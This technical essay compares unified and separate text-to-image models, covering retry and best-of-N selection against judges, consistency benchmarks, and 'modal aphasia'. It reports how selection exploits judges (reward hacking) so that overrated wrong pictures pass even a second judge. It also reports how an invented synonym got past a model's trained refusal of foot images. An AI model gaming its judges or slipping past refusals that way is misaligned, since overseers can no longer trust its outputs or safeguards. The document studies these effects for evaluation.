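Instead of revising a rejected picture, a system can discard it and draw another from the same prompt. For a single request, let $p$, $c$ and $f$ again stand for the generator's error rate, the judge's catch rate and its rate of mistaken rejections. The chance that the judge accepts any one picture is

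$$a = p(1-c) + (1-p)(1-f).$$

If the attempts are independent, the chance that the system gets an accepted picture within $n$ attempts is $1-(1-a)^n$, which approaches 1. The chance that it gets an accepted picture that is *wrong* is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}(1-a)^{k-1}\,p(1-c) = \frac{p(1-c)}{a}\left[1-(1-a)^n\right].$$

The second chance divided by the first is $p(1-c)/a$, which doesn't depend on $n$, so retrying produces more accepted pictures but the same share of them is wrong. In the earlier example, where 20% of pictures are wrong and the judge catches 70% of those, 78% of requests get an accepted picture on the first attempt and 99% within three. About 7.7% of the accepted pictures are wrong in either case.

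This holds for requests of equal difficulty. In a real product, where difficulty varies, retrying can raise the share of accepted pictures that are wrong, even though the judge stays the same. Suppose 80% of requests are easy, with 5% of pictures wrong, and 20% are hard, with 80% wrong, so the average is still 20%. At the first attempt, the judge accepts few pictures for the hard requests, and 7.7% of all accepted pictures are wrong. With three attempts, many more hard requests get an accepted picture, often a wrong one, and the share rises to 11%. With unlimited attempts, it approaches 13%.

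Redrawing also can't produce what the generator almost never draws. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) tested this with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 398 prompts, counting a picture as correct only if two automatic judges both approved it. A single picture was correct 41.2% of the time. When another model picked the best of 16 pictures, this rose to 58.8%, but took 16.4 times as much computing. Going from 16 to 32 pictures added only 1.5 percentage points. A set of 16 contained at least one correct picture for 75.6% of the prompts, so the picking model often passed over a correct picture.

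The results were much worse for prompts that specified a position. A person looking through up to eight pictures found a correct one for only 52% of these prompts, while the first three pictures included a correct one for 76% of the other prompts. For ten prompts, including "A photo of a green laptop left of a pink pizza", 1,024 attempts produced no picture that a person confirmed as correct. Revising helped most with positions in the tests by Jaiswal and colleagues, so a system that keeps putting an object on the wrong side should probably edit the picture instead of drawing it again.

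### How optimizing against a judge backfires

A system that stops at the first acceptable picture has a constant error rate, but one that draws many pictures and keeps the one with the highest score does not, because each additional picture is another chance to find one that the judge overrates.

Suppose a judge scores a generator's pictures and accepts those that get 0.90 or more. It gives 0.90 to the 30% that are correct and 0.30 to the 68% that are plainly wrong. The other 2% are also wrong, but the judge mistakes them for excellent pictures and gives them 0.95.

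| Pictures drawn | Highest-scoring picture is correct | Share of accepted pictures that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 6% |
| 8 | 81% | 16% |
| 16 | 72% | 28% |
| 64 | 27% | 73% |

At first, generating more pictures helps because the system is more likely to have a correct one to choose. Eventually the set almost always contains one of the overrated pictures, which the system always chooses. If the system stopped at the first accepted picture, only 6% of accepted pictures would be wrong, however many attempts it made.

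Researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimization. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same rise and fall when language models solved math problems and another model chose among their answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a theory of when accuracy keeps improving instead, and reports datasets that show each pattern.

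*Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) compared choosing the best of 16, 64 and 256 pictures. When BLIP-2 was the judge, the quality of the chosen pictures fell as the number grew. In *Flash-BoN* (2026), using ImageReward as the judge raised the average ImageReward score from 0.33 to about 1.22 almost immediately, but the chosen pictures tended toward one narrow style, whatever the prompt asked for. Pictures chosen by two other judges reached only about 0.6 on the same scale but were more varied and followed the prompts better. Results from Bhatnagar's modern picking model leveled off but didn't get worse with up to 32 pictures, so a better judge at least delays the problem.

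Bhatnagar also shows that a second judge may not catch the pictures that fooled the first. People found that 29.6% of the pictures selected from sets of 16 were wrong. A separate judge model passed 34.7% of those wrong pictures, compared with 18.8% of unselected wrong pictures. As a result, about 13% of the selected pictures it accepted were wrong, rather than the roughly 8% expected at the lower rate. Two other judge models, one from a different family and one four times as large, also passed a larger share of the selected wrong pictures than of the unselected ones.

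The unselected pictures came from a version of the generator with extra training, so selection may not explain the whole difference. The picking model and the main judge also contained related language models, although different developers had released them.

Revision can cause the same problem if the critic both requests the changes and decides when to stop. Suppose 20 of 100 pictures are wrong and the critic detects 14 of the errors. If revision fixes all 14 and damages nothing, 6 wrong pictures remain. But if 5 of the 14 edits only turn the error into one the critic can't detect, such as an extra mug now half hidden behind the laptop, 11 remain, and the critic would approve all 100 pictures in either case.

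Developers therefore need to measure the error rate of the pictures that the whole procedure releases, which can differ greatly from the rate for single pictures. Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested this with FLUX and sets of 16 pictures in *Calibrate What You SHIP*. When they set the passing score using individual pictures, 31.0% of the released pictures had errors. They then ran the complete procedure on separate test prompts, had an independent judge check only the released pictures, and set the passing score from those results, which reduced the error rate to 16.2%. A stricter passing score can leave more requests without a picture, and the accuracy of the measured rate depends on the judge.

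## Whether one shared model is more consistent than separate ones

A unified model reads and draws pictures with the same weights, so it seems to avoid the lossy captions and mismatched parts of a separate-model system. The argument that it will be more consistent has four steps:

1. Separately trained models represent the same content differently.
2. Text can't carry everything from one model's representation to the other's.
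3. A model that reads and draws with the same weights forms one representation for both tasks.
4. Because reading and drawing both use that representation, their outputs agree.

There is good evidence for the first two claims. A caption can't describe everything on a desk, and even trained connectors, which pass on far more than a caption, change how the representations of different pictures relate to each other. The other two claims, that shared weights produce a shared representation and that a shared representation makes the outputs agree, are doubtful.

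Shared weights could make a model more consistent in two ways. First, information from an image can pass directly to the drawing step as activations instead of through a caption. Second, the model may use words the same way when it describes images and when it draws them, so that a prompt for a "reading lamp" produces the kind of object it would call a "reading lamp". This second benefit should appear even when only text passes between the two steps, and it is the only one that most of the tests measure.

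A model can also be consistent without being accurate. Suppose it confuses left and right both when it draws images and when it describes them. If a user asks for a mug to the left of a laptop, the model draws the mug on the right, then describes it as being on the left. The description matches the request even though the image is wrong.

### Three definitions of consistency

Let $x_i$ be a picture and $x_t$ a text that describes it. The function $f_{i\to t}$ turns a picture into text, and $f_{t\to i}$ turns text into a picture. Let $g_i(x_i,p)$ and $g_t(x_t,p)$ be the picture and the text after editing them by the instruction $p$, such as "make the mug blue".

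*Cyclic consistency*, the absence of drift over a full cycle, can be written as

$$f_{t\to i}\big(f_{i\to t}(x_i)\big) = x_i, \qquad f_{i\to t}\big(f_{t\to i}(x_t)\big) = x_t.$$

One would test the blue mug by first editing the photograph of the desk, then checking whether the mug is still blue after the cycle.

*Forward equivariance* means that editing before a conversion gives the same result as editing after it:

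$$f_{t\to i}\big(g_t(x_t,p)\big) = g_i\big(f_{t\to i}(x_t),p\big), \qquad f_{i\to t}\big(g_i(x_i,p)\big) = g_t\big(f_{i\to t}(x_i),p\big).$$

Changing "red mug" to "blue mug" in a description and then drawing it should give the same picture as drawing the red mug and then recoloring it blue. This requirement only involves converting text to images, so an image generator that can't read pictures at all could meet it.

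*Conjugated equivariance* brings in both directions by placing the edit in the middle of a cycle:

$$f_{i\to t}\big(g_i(f_{t\to i}(x_t),p)\big) = g_t(x_t,p), \qquad f_{t\to i}\big(g_t(f_{i\to t}(x_i),p)\big) = g_i(x_i,p).$$

In the first equation, the system draws the described desk, an editor turns the mug blue in the picture, and the system describes the edited picture. The new description should match the original except that "red" becomes "blue". In the second, the system describes the photograph, an editor changes the color in the text, and the system draws the edited text. The picture should match the photograph except that the mug is blue.

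### ACON: four unified models against mixed pairs

In *Are Any-to-Any Models More Consistent Across Modality Transfers Than Specialists?*, Chung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested all three properties with ACON, a dataset of 1,000 photographs. Half come from COCO, and half are private pictures that volunteers contributed so that no available model could have trained on them. For each photograph, one person wrote a detailed caption, and another tried to recreate the picture from the caption with DALL-E 3 or Imagen 2. A third person compared the two pictures and wrote ten yes-or-no questions, five about their similarities and five about their differences. Each photograph also has three editing instructions, with two questions about each edit.

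The researchers tested four unified models (Chameleon, Emu3, Seed-X and VILA-U), two describers (LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2VL) and two image generators (Flux and SDXL). They paired every model that could read with every model that could draw, so VILA-U, for example, also drew from Qwen2VL's descriptions. Only text or a picture passed between the steps, even when the same model performed both. Other models then answered the ten questions from the final output. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the pairs, where random guessing would get 50%.

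| Reads pictures | Draws pictures | Image to text to image | Text to image to text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | Flux | 61.8 | 63.7 |
| Qwen2VL | Flux | 62.9 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2VL | VILA-U | 63.4 | 57.9 |
| VILA-U | VILA-U | 62.2 | 58.1 |
| Seed-X | Seed-X | 61.8 | 61.5 |
| Emu3 | Emu3 | 58.6 | 60.0 |
| Chameleon | Chameleon | 53.9 | 55.8 |

Qwen2VL and Flux, two separate models, did better than all four unified models in both directions. They led by 5.5 points for text but only 0.7 points for pictures, a gap that could be chance. VILA-U's pictures were slightly closer to the originals when Qwen2VL wrote the descriptions than when VILA-U wrote them itself.

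These scores depend on ability as well as agreement. Chameleon scored poorly when paired with itself, but it also drew poorly from all the other models' descriptions. A fairer comparison predicts each combination's score by adding the reader's average across all partners to the generator's, then subtracting the overall average. By this calculation from the published scores, each unified model scored 0.4 to 2.9 points higher than predicted when paired with itself, in both directions.

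This may be a small benefit of sharing weights, but there are two reasons to doubt it. Chameleon had the largest excess, but its scores were so close to 50% that two weak halves had little room to do worse together than apart. Qwen2VL and Flux also beat their prediction for text by about 3 points, so separately trained models can produce differences of this size too.

Chung and colleagues noticed that the more consistent unified models, Seed-X and VILA-U, convert pictures into vectors or codes that carry meaning related to language. The less consistent ones, Chameleon and Emu3, use codes trained only to reconstruct pictures. A code that restores pixels well may not capture what the picture shows. If this explanation is right, the way a model encodes pictures affects its consistency more than whether one network does both jobs. The explanation is still a guess because it rests on only two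 models of each kind.

The tests with edits found weak consistency in unified models. These models had no general advantage in forward equivariance, although Seed-X and VILA-U did better in text. In conjugated equivariance, each model's reading and drawing agreed stably, except when Chameleon drew. But pairing a unified model with itself was often no better than pairing it with another model.

Chung and colleagues suggest that several edits to the same content reveal a pattern that a single reconstruction misses, and that this pattern fits a shared internal representation. However, the edits changed the caption or picture in the middle of the cycle, and nobody examined the activations. The result shows a weak tendency for a model's reading and drawing to match, but doesn't show what inside the model produces it.

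### Modal aphasia: pictures a model can draw but not describe

A more direct test asks whether a fact that a model can express in a picture is also available to it in words. Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, had ChatGPT-5 draw nine famous film posters from memory. In separate conversations, without any picture, they asked it to describe the same posters. (Aphasia in people is an inability to produce or understand language.)

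Claude Opus 4.1 compared each drawing and description with the real poster and compiled a list of requirements, which the researchers checked by hand. The descriptions failed 45% of the requirements on average, and the drawings about 6%. For the second Harry Potter film, the drawing was almost exact, but the description gave Harry a wand instead of a sword and added Dumbledore, Snape, Draco Malfoy and a phoenix, none of whom appear on the poster.

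Some of this gap comes from the method. The researchers chose detailed posters that ChatGPT-5 reproduced well, and excluded Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Grok because those couldn't reproduce them. When ChatGPT-5 drew several versions, they kept the best. Their list of requirements also included things that should be absent, such as "Snape is not present", which they took from mistakes the model had already made, nearly all in descriptions. Without those items, the gap is smaller but still very large, with error rates of about 35% for descriptions and 5% for drawings, based on the counts printed for one grading run.

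A bigger problem is that OpenAI hasn't published ChatGPT-5's architecture. Aerni and colleagues argue that ChatGPT-5 probably uses a joint representation of text and pictures, partly because it can edit pictures accurately across several messages. But if a separate image model stored the posters, the language model's failure to describe them would not be surprising.

The researchers ran a controlled experiment on two open models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, which each use a single language backbone for both text and images. They created 600 portraits of fictional people, one for every combination of four eye colors, six hair colors, five hairstyles and five accessory options, and gave each person a random name. They trained the models to draw each person's portrait from the name. Only the backbone's weights could change, so everything the models learned about the faces had to be stored there.

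Afterward, the models could draw the portraits with mostly correct features. But when asked multiple-choice questions about the same people, such as the color of someone's eyes, they scored barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Open questions would have been harder, because they offer no options to choose from.

In another experiment, Aerni and colleagues invented words for shapes, colors, patterns and positions, and trained the models on 672 of the 840 possible combinations. The models could also draw the combinations they hadn't trained on, so they must have learned what each word stood for rather than memorizing whole pictures. Yet they couldn't explain the words reliably. Janus-Pro put shapes in the right position in about 97% of its pictures, but did worse than guessing when asked which position a word meant.

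Storing a fact in shared weights therefore doesn't make it available to every task that uses those weights. The backbone was trained to go from a name to the parts of a picture, but not from the same name to the words "green eyes", and the first ability evidently didn't produce the second. Aerni and colleagues compare this with the "reversal curse", in which a language model that has learned "A is B" often can't infer that B is A.

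The experiment doesn't show which of the two doubtful claims was false. The backbone may never have formed a common representation of each face, or it may have formed one that it couldn't use when generating text. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by training a small classifier to extract the eye color from the activations that follow a name.

The result may also apply less to ordinary training than Aerni and colleagues suggest when they call modal aphasia a "fundamental property" of current unified models. They taught the faces in one direction only, whereas large training collections pair many pictures with descriptions. Such descriptions are probably rare for film posters. When a user uploads a photograph of a desk, the model can use the photograph and doesn't have to rely on memory.

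The gap also matters for safeguards. In another test, the researchers taught Janus-Pro that "secondary balance units" meant feet, then trained it to refuse requests for pictures of feet. It refused 89% of requests that used ordinary words, but only 24% of those that used the phrase.

Aerni and colleagues think models may need to draw a picture and inspect it before they describe something from memory. Telling ChatGPT-5 to "visualize" the poster first didn't help, because it produced no picture. A system of separate models can already draw and inspect by sending the generator's picture to a describer. The proposed fix would therefore bring back one of the hand-offs that a unified model was supposed to make unnecessary.

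### The same fact in words and in pictures

The gap is often in the opposite direction. In *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 646 questions that a model can answer in text or with an image, for example "Who is he?" and "Generate an image of him." A judge model marked the answers, and it agreed with people on 92% of a sample.

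BAGEL answered 88.2% of the world-knowledge questions correctly in text, 58.5% correctly in pictures, and 52.2% correctly in both. If success in text and success in pictures were independent, the expected share correct in both would be $0.882 \times 0.585$, or 51.6%. Knowing which of BAGEL's written answers were right therefore barely helps predict which of its pictures were right. Given its separate scores, the share correct in both had to fall between 46.7% and 58.5%, but a model that used the same knowledge for text and pictures should have come closer to 58.5%.

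The study also trained models on new facts in one form alone. These facts often failed to carry over to the other form, where outdated facts persisted. This supports the result for invented faces. It also means that a developer who corrects a fact in a unified model's text can't assume that the pictures will change too.

Wang, Zekas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, broke 2,000 photographs into more than 31,000 individual facts about objects, attributes and relations. For each fact, they checked whether a model's answer about the photograph agreed with what it drew from a prompt containing the same fact. How well a model answered or drew was a poor predictor of how well its answers and drawings agreed. BAGEL, for example, could identify relations that it failed to draw, while OmniGen drew attributes that it failed to recognize.

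According to the paper, consistency depended on how tightly the training goals for reading and drawing were connected, and sharing an architecture was not enough. That matches ACON's tentative finding about how models encode pictures. But the study tested only unified models, so it can't show whether separate models would have been less consistent.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Training may produce agreement even if shared weights alone don't. *UniCorn* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained BAGEL on material it had generated itself. BAGEL wrote 5,000 prompts, drew eight pictures for each and scored them. The researchers then trained it to draw the best pictures, describe them, predict the scores and turn worse pictures into better ones.

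UniCycle, a text-to-image-to-text test with 1,401 items, was built to measure the effect. The model draws a picture from a prompt and then answers questions about its picture. An outside judge model from the Qwen family compares the answers with the prompt. The "hard" score is the percentage of prompts for which every answer is right.

| Model | UniCycle hard score |
|---|---|
| Janus-Pro | 9.9 |
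| Show-o2 | 36.1 |
| BAGEL | 36.6 |
| BAGEL trained with a stronger outside model's data | 40.0 |
| BAGEL trained on its own data (UniCorn) | 46.5 |

UniCorn's ten-point gain over BAGEL doesn't by itself show better agreement, because its pictures also followed prompts better. Better pictures would raise the score even if a different model answered the questions. Han and colleagues tested separately how well UniCorn read images and found no significant improvement.

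In the row above UniCorn, Qwen3-VL, a much larger model, provided the prompts and scores. The resulting version of BAGEL drew about as well as UniCorn on other tests but scored 6.5 points lower on UniCycle. Training BAGEL on its own judgments may therefore have made it draw in a way that better matches how it reads pictures. The researchers could have tested this by having one outside model answer the questions about both versions' pictures. If UniCorn's lead disappeared, that lead would have come from the model agreeing with itself, not from better pictures.

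Janus-Pro's score also doesn't fit well with the idea that tighter sharing brings more consistency. Han and colleagues describe Janus-Pro as tightly coupled and BAGEL as having decoupled parts for reading and drawing images, yet BAGEL scored almost four times as high. BAGEL is also larger and generally stronger, so the comparison can't show that decoupling helps. UniCycle included no pair of separate models.

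Su, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *UniGame*, took a different approach and set the two abilities against each other. They added a small network that slightly alters the visual vectors inside a unified model. The model's own decoder turns the altered vectors into a picture, and CLIP checks that the picture still fits the text. The small network learns to make alterations that cause wrong answers, while the reading side learns to answer correctly anyway:

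$$\min_{\theta_U}\max_{\theta_C}\;\Big[\mathcal{L}_U(\theta_U)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_C(\theta_C;\theta_U)\Big].$$

Here $\theta_U$ is the set of weights used for reading, and $\theta_C$ is the small network's weights. $\mathcal{L}_U$ measures errors on ordinary pictures and on a stored set of difficult ones. $\mathcal{L}_C$ measures the errors that the alterations cause, minus a penalty for large alterations, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts.

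With this training, Janus-Pro's "consistency score" rose from 63.66 to 68.32, compared with 64.72 after ordinary extra training. But the score combines two tests:

$$\text{Consistency} = 0.6 \times \text{UnifiedBench} + 0.4 \times (100 \times \text{WISE}).$$

In UnifiedBench, the model captions each of 100 pictures, redraws it from the caption, and gets a score for how similar the new picture is to the original. WISE scores drawings made from prompts that require general knowledge, and doesn't involve reading pictures. The UnifiedBench score rose from 82.77 to 85.20, which adds about 1.5 points to the combined score. The WISE score rose from 0.35 to 0.43, which adds 3.2 points. So more than two-thirds of the reported gain in consistency came from better drawing.

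Reported gains from later methods are also modest. *UniPath* (2026) raised BAGEL's overall score on UnifiedBench from 0.8346 to 0.8380. *LatentUMM* (2026), which aims to align reading and drawing inside the model's vector space, reports improvements on tests that need both. In its experiments, ordinary fine-tuning was competitive on the separate tasks but did worse on tests that combined them.

Training for agreement may not require a fully shared network. UniGame also improved two models that Su and colleagues assembled themselves. One combined a Qwen language model, a separate image encoder and Stable Diffusion 1.5. Developers who can train the connections between existing parts might get some of the same benefit.

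### Whether drawing helps a model read

A unified model could also draw pictures to help it reason, as a person might draw a grid over a maze to solve it. Zhu, Kan and colleagues tested this in *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* (August 2026), using six kinds of visual puzzle, including mazes, Sokoban and sliding blocks. A program checked whether each complete solution worked, so models couldn't score by guessing among a few options.

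In the most reliable method, the model added a grid and coordinates to the picture, then reasoned in words. The researchers also supplied perfect grids to test how much drawing quality mattered. In addition, they had separate Qwen models work from grids that other models drew. The table shows the percentage of easy mazes solved.

| Model that solves the maze | Source of the generated grid | No grid | Generated grid | Perfect grid |
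|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | BAGEL | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| LongCat-Next | LongCat-Next | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Nano Banana 2 | Nano Banana 2 | 35 | 55 | 85 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Nano Banana 2 | 25 | 45 | 90 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Nano Banana 2 | 70 | 83 | 100 |

Nano Banana 2, which the study classes as a unified model, gained 20 points from its own grids. Qwen3.5-9B, a separate model, gained just as much from the same grids. Qwen3.6-Plus gained less but had less room to improve, and its final score was far higher than Nano Banana 2's. In this test, a strong reader mattered much more than using the same model to read and draw. Judging from the scores, there were only 20 easy mazes, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 55% and 83% is large enough to take seriously.

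Zhu and colleagues conclude that weak reading is the main bottleneck, because most open unified models failed even when given perfect grids. That is plausible for the mazes, but many of the models scored zero on other puzzles whatever help they received. On puzzles that hard, better drawing can't raise scores until reading improves too.

An incorrect drawing could reduce accuracy more than random noise did. Qwen3.5-27B solved 60% of the easy mazes without a grid, 20% when the researchers replaced the grid with random noise, and under 2% with plausible but wrong grids from Qwen-Image. A false picture can mislead the next step just as a false caption can, and sharing weights wouldn't prevent this.

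The study also found a flaw in earlier tests that had seemed to favor unified models. In those tests, a model drew the puzzle's new state after every move, but the procedure ran for exactly as many moves as the best solution needed, which gave away part of the answer. Show-o2 solved 56.6% of the easy parking puzzles with this hint and none after Zhu and colleagues removed it.

### What the comparisons can't separate

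None of these studies isolates the effect of sharing weights. The unified models also differ from the separate ones in size, training data, amount of training and the quality of their parts. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that they tested finished models and so can't say which of these factors caused the results.

Knowledge and reasoning cause a further mismatch. In the study of questions with answers in text or pictures, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 drew correct answers to 56% of the reasoning questions, while the image generators FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image managed about 5%. Neither generator had a language model to work out the answer first, so a fair test of whether joining language and drawing helps would compare GPT-Image-1 with a whole separate-model system. In such a system, the orchestrator could turn "the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*" into "Gabriel García Márquez" before the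 generator received the prompt.

The same study also gives an example in favor of separate parts. Wang, Chen and colleagues report that OmniGen2, which uses FLUX.1-dev for drawing, drew 36% of the answers about world knowledge correctly, compared with 57% for FLUX.1-dev alone. Attaching a good generator to a language model evidently doesn't guarantee better drawings.

External tools can distort the results too. ACON used one outside model to edit pictures and others to edit text and answer the questions, because unified models weren't good at editing. A bad edit therefore lowers a system's score even if its own conversions are perfect. Mistakes in scoring make systems look more alike than they are. Suppose an output really gets a share $r$ of the questions right, and the scoring model reads each answer correctly with probability $a$, independently of everything else. The measured share is

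$$m = ar + (1-a)(1-r).$$

If $a$ is 0.8, two sets of outputs that are correct 80% and 70% of the time score 68% and 62%, so a ten-point difference shrinks to six. Some of the small differences ACON reports between unified models and mixed pairs may therefore be larger in reality, whichever group they favor.

A scoring tool may also give higher scores to models from its own family. In ACON, a Qwen model answered the questions from the final descriptions, and Qwen2VL, from the same family, wrote some of those descriptions. This could have helped the pairing of Qwen2VL and Flux get the best text score. But Qwen2VL did slightly worse than LLaVA-NeXT when SDXL generated the images, so there is no sign of a consistent advantage.

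A controlled experiment would start with three copies of one pretrained network. The first would learn both to read and to draw, the second only to read, and the third only to draw, all from the same pictures and captions. The researchers would have to match either the total training or the total size, since two networks have twice as many weights as one. Chung and colleagues call for controlled studies of how each part of a model's design affects consistency, and note that these take a lot of computing power.

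None of these experiments tested whether the best separate models of late 2026 preserve a user's photograph better or worse than the best unified ones. ACON's models date from 2024 or earlier, and the August 2026 study compared strong recent readers and generators only on puzzles.

### What each design offers

Separate models are easier to replace, and the readable messages they pass to each other make errors easier to trace. VILA-U's results in ACON suggest that a better image-describing model can help even when a unified model generates the images.

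In a chain of separate models, extra training for the image generator also can't damage the describer, because the two don't share weights. When Han and colleagues trained BAGEL, a shared network, on its best pictures alone, without the captions, scores and corrections, its drawing improved a little, but its accuracy on pairs of confusing pictures in MMVP fell from 69.3% to 7.1%. Training on the full mixture of material prevented this drop.

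The main advantage of a unified model is that it can draw from a photograph without first putting it into words. The color of the oak and the exact position of the notebook can reach the drawing step as activations. ACON couldn't measure this benefit because it passed only text or finished pictures between steps, and UniCycle and UnifiedBench don't measure it either. A separate image generator that accepts the user's photograph can get part of this benefit.

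Joint training may bring further gains. UniGame raised Janus-Pro's accuracy on one set of questions about pictures from 78.2% to 83.4%, compared with 79.5% for ordinary extra training, and slightly raised its score for drawing. UniCorn used BAGEL's own ability to judge pictures to improve its drawing, without outside data. Two separate models can also train on each other's output, but their developers have to connect them and may not have access to both sets of weights.

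A unified model that checks its own picture uses the same weights for drawing and checking, which raises a particular concern that it will miss its own mistakes, such as a mug in the wrong place. Its developer can still have a separately trained model check the picture against the user's original request. This adds a hand-off, but the second model receives the picture itself instead of a caption.
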